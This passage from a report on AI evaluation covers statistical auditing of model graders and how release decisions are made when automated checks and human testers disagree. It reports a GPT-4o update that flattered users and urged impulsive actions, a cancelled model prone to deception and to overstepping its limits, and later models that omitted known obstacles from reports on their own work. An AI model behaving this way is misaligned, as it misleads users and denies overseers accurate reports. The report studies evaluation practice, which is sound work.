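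The counts are approximate because an automated judge decided which responses were unsafe. It agreed with one of the researchers on 80% of the 200 responses that the researcher scored.

Review aimed only at the riskiest cases can't show how many errors escape overall. In the riskiest tenth of Qwen's prompts, 41% produced unsafe responses. Applying that percentage to all 4,923 prompts would give an estimate of about 2,000 hidden failures, but there were only 790. Counting only the failures in the riskiest tenth would give 201. To get close to 790, a tester would also need a random sample of the other 4,430 prompts, of which 13% failed.

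A team can't infer from clean results in a targeted review that the outputs it skipped are also sound. If a new model starts making mistakes in small, routine changes, a team that reads only large ones may find nothing wrong for months. Reviewing only the outputs that a grader is unsure about also misses the errors that the grader confidently accepts.

A team can get most of the benefit of reviewing the riskiest changes, and still estimate how many errors get through, by keeping some reviews for a random sample of the rest. Suppose 1,000 changes pass the tests each month, 50 of them are wrong, and the team has time for 100 reviews. Reviewing 100 changes at random would find about 5 errors. If reviews of the riskiest changes find errors at 2.5 times the average rate, 100 such reviews would find 12 or 13. Reviewing the 70 riskiest changes and a random 30 of the rest would find about 10.

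The team estimates the total number of errors by scaling up only the random part of its review. If it finds 9 errors in the 70 riskiest changes and 1 in the 30 random ones, the other 930 changes contain an estimated 31 errors, so the estimated total is 40. One month's estimate is very rough because it uses only 30 random reviews. Over ten months the team will have 300, which it can combine if its model and tests stay the same.

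### Choosing what scarce experts see

Sometimes a false rejection does more harm than a false pass. An AI system might produce hundreds of attempted proofs of a mathematical conjecture, only a few of which are correct. Experts can't read them all, but discarding a correct one could mean losing a discovery. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast check for this situation. The check is designed to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones it rejects below a set limit. Experts review everything that passes.

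If a share p of candidates are valid, and the check rejects a share a of the valid ones and a share t of the invalid ones, the number of expert reviews for each valid solution that gets through is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − a))

If 5% of candidates are valid and there is no fast check, experts review 20 candidates for each valid one. The table applies the formula to results on 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, with a limit of 5% on wrongly rejected valid solutions:

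| Fast check | Invalid solutions rejected | Expert reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Repeated votes by one model | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| Separate search for errors and check of each one | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| The same, with extra training for the checking step | 89.6% | 3.1 |

Splitting the work into two steps gives better results. The first step divides a solution into smaller and smaller parts and searches each for possible errors. This produces many false alarms, so the second step examines each suspected error and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Judging one specific objection is easier for a model than judging a whole proof. Across all the benchmarks, the method sent experts 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, or 57% fewer with the extra training.

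Nie and colleagues used weaker models to imitate problems too hard for the model doing the checking. They also used the method on current research, where it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they examined. It also helped an AI system resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a major area of modern mathematics, and experts confirmed the proofs.

These results make a good case for using a fast check to decide what experts read, rather than to replace them. However, the researchers picked each cut-off using benchmark problems with known answers. On new problems, the check could reject more than 5% of valid solutions, and nobody would notice because experts never see rejected work. A small audit of the rejects is unlikely to help, because in the example only about one in every 270 discarded candidates would be valid. It would be more informative to regularly run known-valid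 solutions through the check and count how many it rejects.

For code changes, passing a bad change is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because the bad change may reach users, while the rejected one can go to a human reviewer. The team would set a limit on false passes and try to keep the number of human reviews low.

### Correcting a grader's score with a few audits

Audits can also correct a fast score instead of replacing it. In *prediction-powered inference*, a team runs a model grader on every item and has experts judge a random sample. It then adjusts the grader's overall score by the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the grader's on that sample. Counting each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as 0:

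Estimated score = average grader verdict on all items + average of (expert verdict − grader verdict) on audited items

Suppose a grader accepts 82% of a model's 10,000 answers, and experts judge 200 of them at random:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 148 | 20 |
| Grader rejects | 6 | 26 |

The grader accepted 20 answers that the experts rejected and rejected 6 that they accepted. The average difference is (6 − 20)/200, or −7 percentage points, so the estimated score is 82 − 7 = 75%. The experts accepted 154 of the 200 answers, so the audits alone would have given 77%. The sample was slightly easier than average, since the grader accepted 84% of it compared with 82% overall, and the method also corrects for that.

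The 95% interval around the estimate is about ±5 percentage points, compared with about ±6 for the audits alone. If a grader is poor enough, the basic method can give a wider interval than the audits alone. A tuned version avoids this by giving a weaker grader less weight. In this example, it narrows the interval to about ±4.7 points. Matching that precision without the grader would take about 310 audits.

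*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods in simulations. Intervals based on uncorrected grader scores often missed the true value. The tuned version's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the basic version's. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

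A correction based on one model's outputs can be wrong for another's, so a team that compares two models should audit the outputs of both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this problem makes comparisons less reliable than scores for a single model.

### How much human judgement a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a grader's verdicts match the experts' at least half the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation answers correctly. Then no unbiased method that uses the grader can reduce the number of expert judgements needed for a given precision by more than half. This holds however many items the grader scores, provided that experts judge randomly chosen items and every verdict is yes or no.

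The limit applies even when agreement is very high. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time but finds none of the wrong ones. The grader's usefulness depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the experts'. With the grader, each audit is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) audits without one. Dorner and colleagues proved that under their condition ρ² can't be more than 0.5, so each audit is worth at most two.

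In the paper's experiments, savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, graders that gave yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half of the human labels only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, savings sometimes approached half but never reached it. The models tested are old, but the proof does not depend on which models a team uses.

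The limit does not apply to the earlier example, because the grader agreed with the experts on 87% of answers while the model got only about 75% right. Even so, the grader reduced the number of audits needed by only about a third.

A grader can save more labels when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum saving rises from half of the labels to three quarters. Sampling audits separately from easy and hard items may also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that using a grader this way rarely saved more than half of the labels for leading models.

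The limit applies to measuring a model's average score, not to how many individual errors a grader can catch. A team might therefore rely on a grader for most of its checking and still need nearly as many expert judgements as before to report an accurate score.

An uncorrected grader can also rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for a series of invented models, each correcting more of Claude's mistakes than the last. The more accurate models got lower scores because they lost marks wherever they were right and GPT-4 was wrong.

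### Testing whether a grader can replace human raters

For qualities such as helpfulness or the clarity of a summary, there may be no correct answer apart from what people think. A team that wants to stop paying raters then needs to know whether the grader is as good as one of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

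1. Leave out one rater. For each item, compare how well the grader and the missing rater agree with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate how often the grader does at least as well as the missing rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the rater's figure, because human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
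4. Use a statistical test to check whether the grader's figure is higher than the reduced one by more than chance would explain.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose a grader agrees with the other experts better than expert A does on 20 of 100 items, A agrees better on 25, and they tie on 55. The grader does at least as well as A on 75% of items, and A does at least as well as the grader on 80%. With a margin of 0.2, the grader has to exceed 60% (80% minus 20 points), and its 75% is further above that than chance would easily explain.

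On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one model passed with at least one form of instructions. Results often varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model that could process the images passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. A team should therefore test each quality separately, because it may be able to replace its raters for some qualities but not others.

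The original test requires the same raters to judge every item, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the grader's rating, and measures how much agreement changes. With the default settings, the grader passes if the evidence shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in 35% of the combinations tried, and in 47% with the best instructions for each model.

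Both tests compare the grader with a typical rater, so a grader can pass even if it is worse than the team's best expert. They also measure agreement rather than truth, so if all the raters prefer confident answers and overlook factual mistakes, a grader that does the same will pass. Where someone can establish the facts, a planted-error test better shows whether the grader can take over.

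## Deciding a release when automated results and human testers disagree

Slow review catches no additional problems, however good the reviewers are, if the team always follows the fast check when the two disagree. OpenAI made the mistake of following the fast check over its reviewers when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

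The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

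OpenAI had checked the update in four main ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test tasks) | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
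| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and usage | Users seemed to like it |

No check specifically targeted sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

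The A/B test was particularly weak evidence here, because it counted thumbs-up ratings and OpenAI had just optimised the model partly to win them.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

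OpenAI has since described the launch as "the wrong call". A record of review coverage would have shown nothing unusual, because the experts did test the model. But their objection was vague, and OpenAI's account does not include how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they often had, launching was a reasonable risk at the time. A sycophancy test might have caught the problem without forcing a choice between the testers and the metrics.

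### Which promises OpenAI has kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process and publish the known limitations of each update. In some cases it would first offer a trial version to volunteers.

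In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The model had scored poorly on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task. Because these problems showed up in the tests, the case does not show whether OpenAI would stop a launch on testers' judgement when the metrics looked good.

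OpenAI also disclosed a fault in the next version, GPT-6.2, released in November. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI therefore kept its promise to publish limitations but did not treat every decline in behaviour as a reason to block a release.

OpenAI's tests of behaviour are now broader. *How we measure alignment* lists evaluations of whether models mislead users and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's statement of how models should behave. It also describes how OpenAI compares test results with behaviour in real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real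 use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they did not show how often each model would respect warnings in real use.

### Automated tests for every release, expert studies for some

OpenAI has a more formal process for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten days before the GPT-4o update reached all users, sets out two kinds of test. *Scalable evaluations* are automated and run on every model the framework covers. *Deep dives* are slower studies, such as expert testing or laboratory trials, that provide evidence on whether the automated results are right.

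Each scalable evaluation has an *indicative threshold*, a score fixed in advance that suggests a model may be dangerous. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend safeguards, ask for a deep dive, or decide that a model below the thresholds needs no further action.

This is a sensible way to keep up with frequent releases, but a reassuring automated result can mean that no one investigates further. If OpenAI mostly ran deep dives on models that scored near or above a threshold, the results would have verification bias. Some of the framework's periodic deep dives have to examine models that the tests rated as safe, to find dangerous ones that the tests missed.

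The advisory group makes a recommendation about a release, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group if necessary. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework would probably not have helped with GPT-4o, since it covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

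Four days before OpenAI published the framework, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter in reporting that the company had cut safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

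According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the process more efficient. That is compatible with the report of shorter tests, because automation can save time and also displace slow review. Whether the shorter tests did harm depends on what testers would have found with more time. Critics also objected that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of its models, and the company answered that these were nearly identical to the final ones.

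Cutting testing time mainly affects faults that are hard to find. In Lijo's model, if testers need one day on average to find a fault, they will almost certainly find it within a week. If they need 30 days on average, they have only a 21% chance of finding it in a week but more than a 99% chance in six months. A team that cuts testing to a week could therefore keep finding nearly all the easy faults and see no sign that it was missing the harder ones.

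OpenAI has since added more review. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Under the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a risk is acceptably low. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had described fully rigorous safety cases as a goal, so the quality of safety cases may still vary.

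Outsiders are also starting to examine the fast checks. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Transluce, will spend six weeks studying the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. A second study, planned for early 2027, would also look at how the results inform release decisions. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

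### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic moved from automated tests to human judgement to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that can do this requires a written case that Anthropic has identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the automated tests were meant to rule out a model's ability to do a researcher's job if it failed short research tasks. Passing those tasks doesn't prove that a model has the ability. Opus 4.6 passed most of the thresholds. In one task, using an experimental set-up, it made a program run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. Most of the tests could therefore no longer distinguish models below the danger level from models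 above it.

Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered yes, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view. Each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was zero out of 16.

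The follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers. If any of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question, Anthropic would not have found out. Questioning everyone again would have avoided this bias. Anthropic also had not decided in advance how many yes answers would count as crossing the threshold. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and the final answers were sound, zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of staff thinking the model could do the job.

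In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects to the wording as well. Someone who saw a 10% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have answered no, even though that chance may be enough to justify stronger safeguards. He also suspects that the follow-up reminded people how much depended on their answer.

METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which also covers Opus 4.6. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research showing that similar surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. METR also thinks Anthropic overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The median survey respondent estimated a productivity gain of 100%, or twice as much work in the same time, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously. However, these estimates are no more reliable than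 the survey's other answers.

The survey was therefore too weak to settle the question alone. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was in a "gray zone" and prepared the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. This reduced the consequences of a wrong answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. The review came out in March, too late to affect the release. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

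Anthropic had better evidence from human review on biology, because people had tried the model on relevant work, while the staff survey asked people to forecast what it might do with better tools. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's first model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in an automated computational biology set. However, more than a dozen experts who tested it found that it could not consistently produce new biological ideas. In a separate trial, people working with the model still made critical errors that would have ruined their procedures. Anthropic judged that the model was below the danger threshold.

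### Rules for resolving a disagreement

A team can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a procedure before it sees any results:

1. Decide which results can block the release, including results from human testers, and who can overrule them. For a survey or a panel, set the number of objections that counts.
2. Give testers the version that will be released and enough time to find faults that take several days to appear.
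3. Ask each tester to write down any objections before seeing the automated results or talking to other testers. The note should include examples, how serious the problem is and whether the tester would hold the release.
4. If the testers and the fast check disagree, pause the release for a fixed period and investigate.
5. If the fault is real, fix it and add a test for it. If time runs out without an answer, the person responsible should decide, record why, and name the results that would trigger a rollback.

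Objections written down before the launch are harder to forget or reinterpret afterwards. Asking testers for their objections before they see the automated scores also protects the independence that reviewers lost in the ChatGPT code review experiment.

Outside testers often get too little time. Mowshowitz notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment. A team should record the lack of a formal assessment as missing evidence, not as a pass.

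An investigation should turn a vague objection into something the team can measure. For GPT-4o, testers could have shown colleagues the parts of conversations that felt wrong, and the colleagues could have looked for a pattern. If they suspected that the model was too agreeable, they could have described the same bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each approved. If the old version approved 10% of the plans and the new one 30%, about 60 prompts for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team could write the prompts and grade the responses in a day or two.

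The team also needs to decide what happens while the question remains open. For security alerts, a different kind of decision, OpenAI now has a strict default. If its monitoring system indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4o, launching it although nobody had explained the testers' concern. A product release can allow days instead of minutes to investigate, but if the possible harm is serious, the default should still be to wait unless the team can show that the concern is unfounded.

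If the harm would be minor and easy to undo, the team might instead continue with a staged release and watch for the problem the testers described.

### The cost of false alarms

Human testers will sometimes object to good updates, and delaying those updates makes users wait longer for improvements. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault that the fast check misses, and that a tester objects to 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, that tester will object to 3 faulty ones and 19 sound ones. If the tester could veto releases, about 86% of the blocked updates would be sound.

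Investigating an objection sets a project back much less than cancelling the update does. If each investigation takes two days and always reaches the right answer, 22 investigations delay releases by 44 days in total and stop 3 faulty updates. Investigating is worthwhile if a faulty release does more harm than about 15 days of delay.

Adding testers makes false alarms more common unless the team also requires more than one objection. The table assumes that testers judge independently:

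| What triggers an investigation | Faulty updates investigated, out of 5 | Sound updates investigated, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One tester objects | 3 | 19 |
| At least one of ten testers objects | 5 | 85 |
| At least four of ten testers object | 4.7 | 11.5 |

Requiring four objections catches more faults than relying on one tester and causes fewer false alarms. The delay falls to about seven days for each faulty update stopped. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so at these rates it would have needed to investigate less than once a year.

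Testers with similar tastes will often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. Requiring a fixed number of objections to block a release can also mean ignoring the only specialist who understands a problem. One objection should therefore be enough if the tester can reproduce a serious fault.

The team can replace these assumed rates with real ones by recording every objection and what happened afterwards. It should also investigate some updates that drew no objections, to avoid verification bias. If a tester is no more likely to object to a faulty update than to a sound one, the team can stop pausing releases for that tester's objections.
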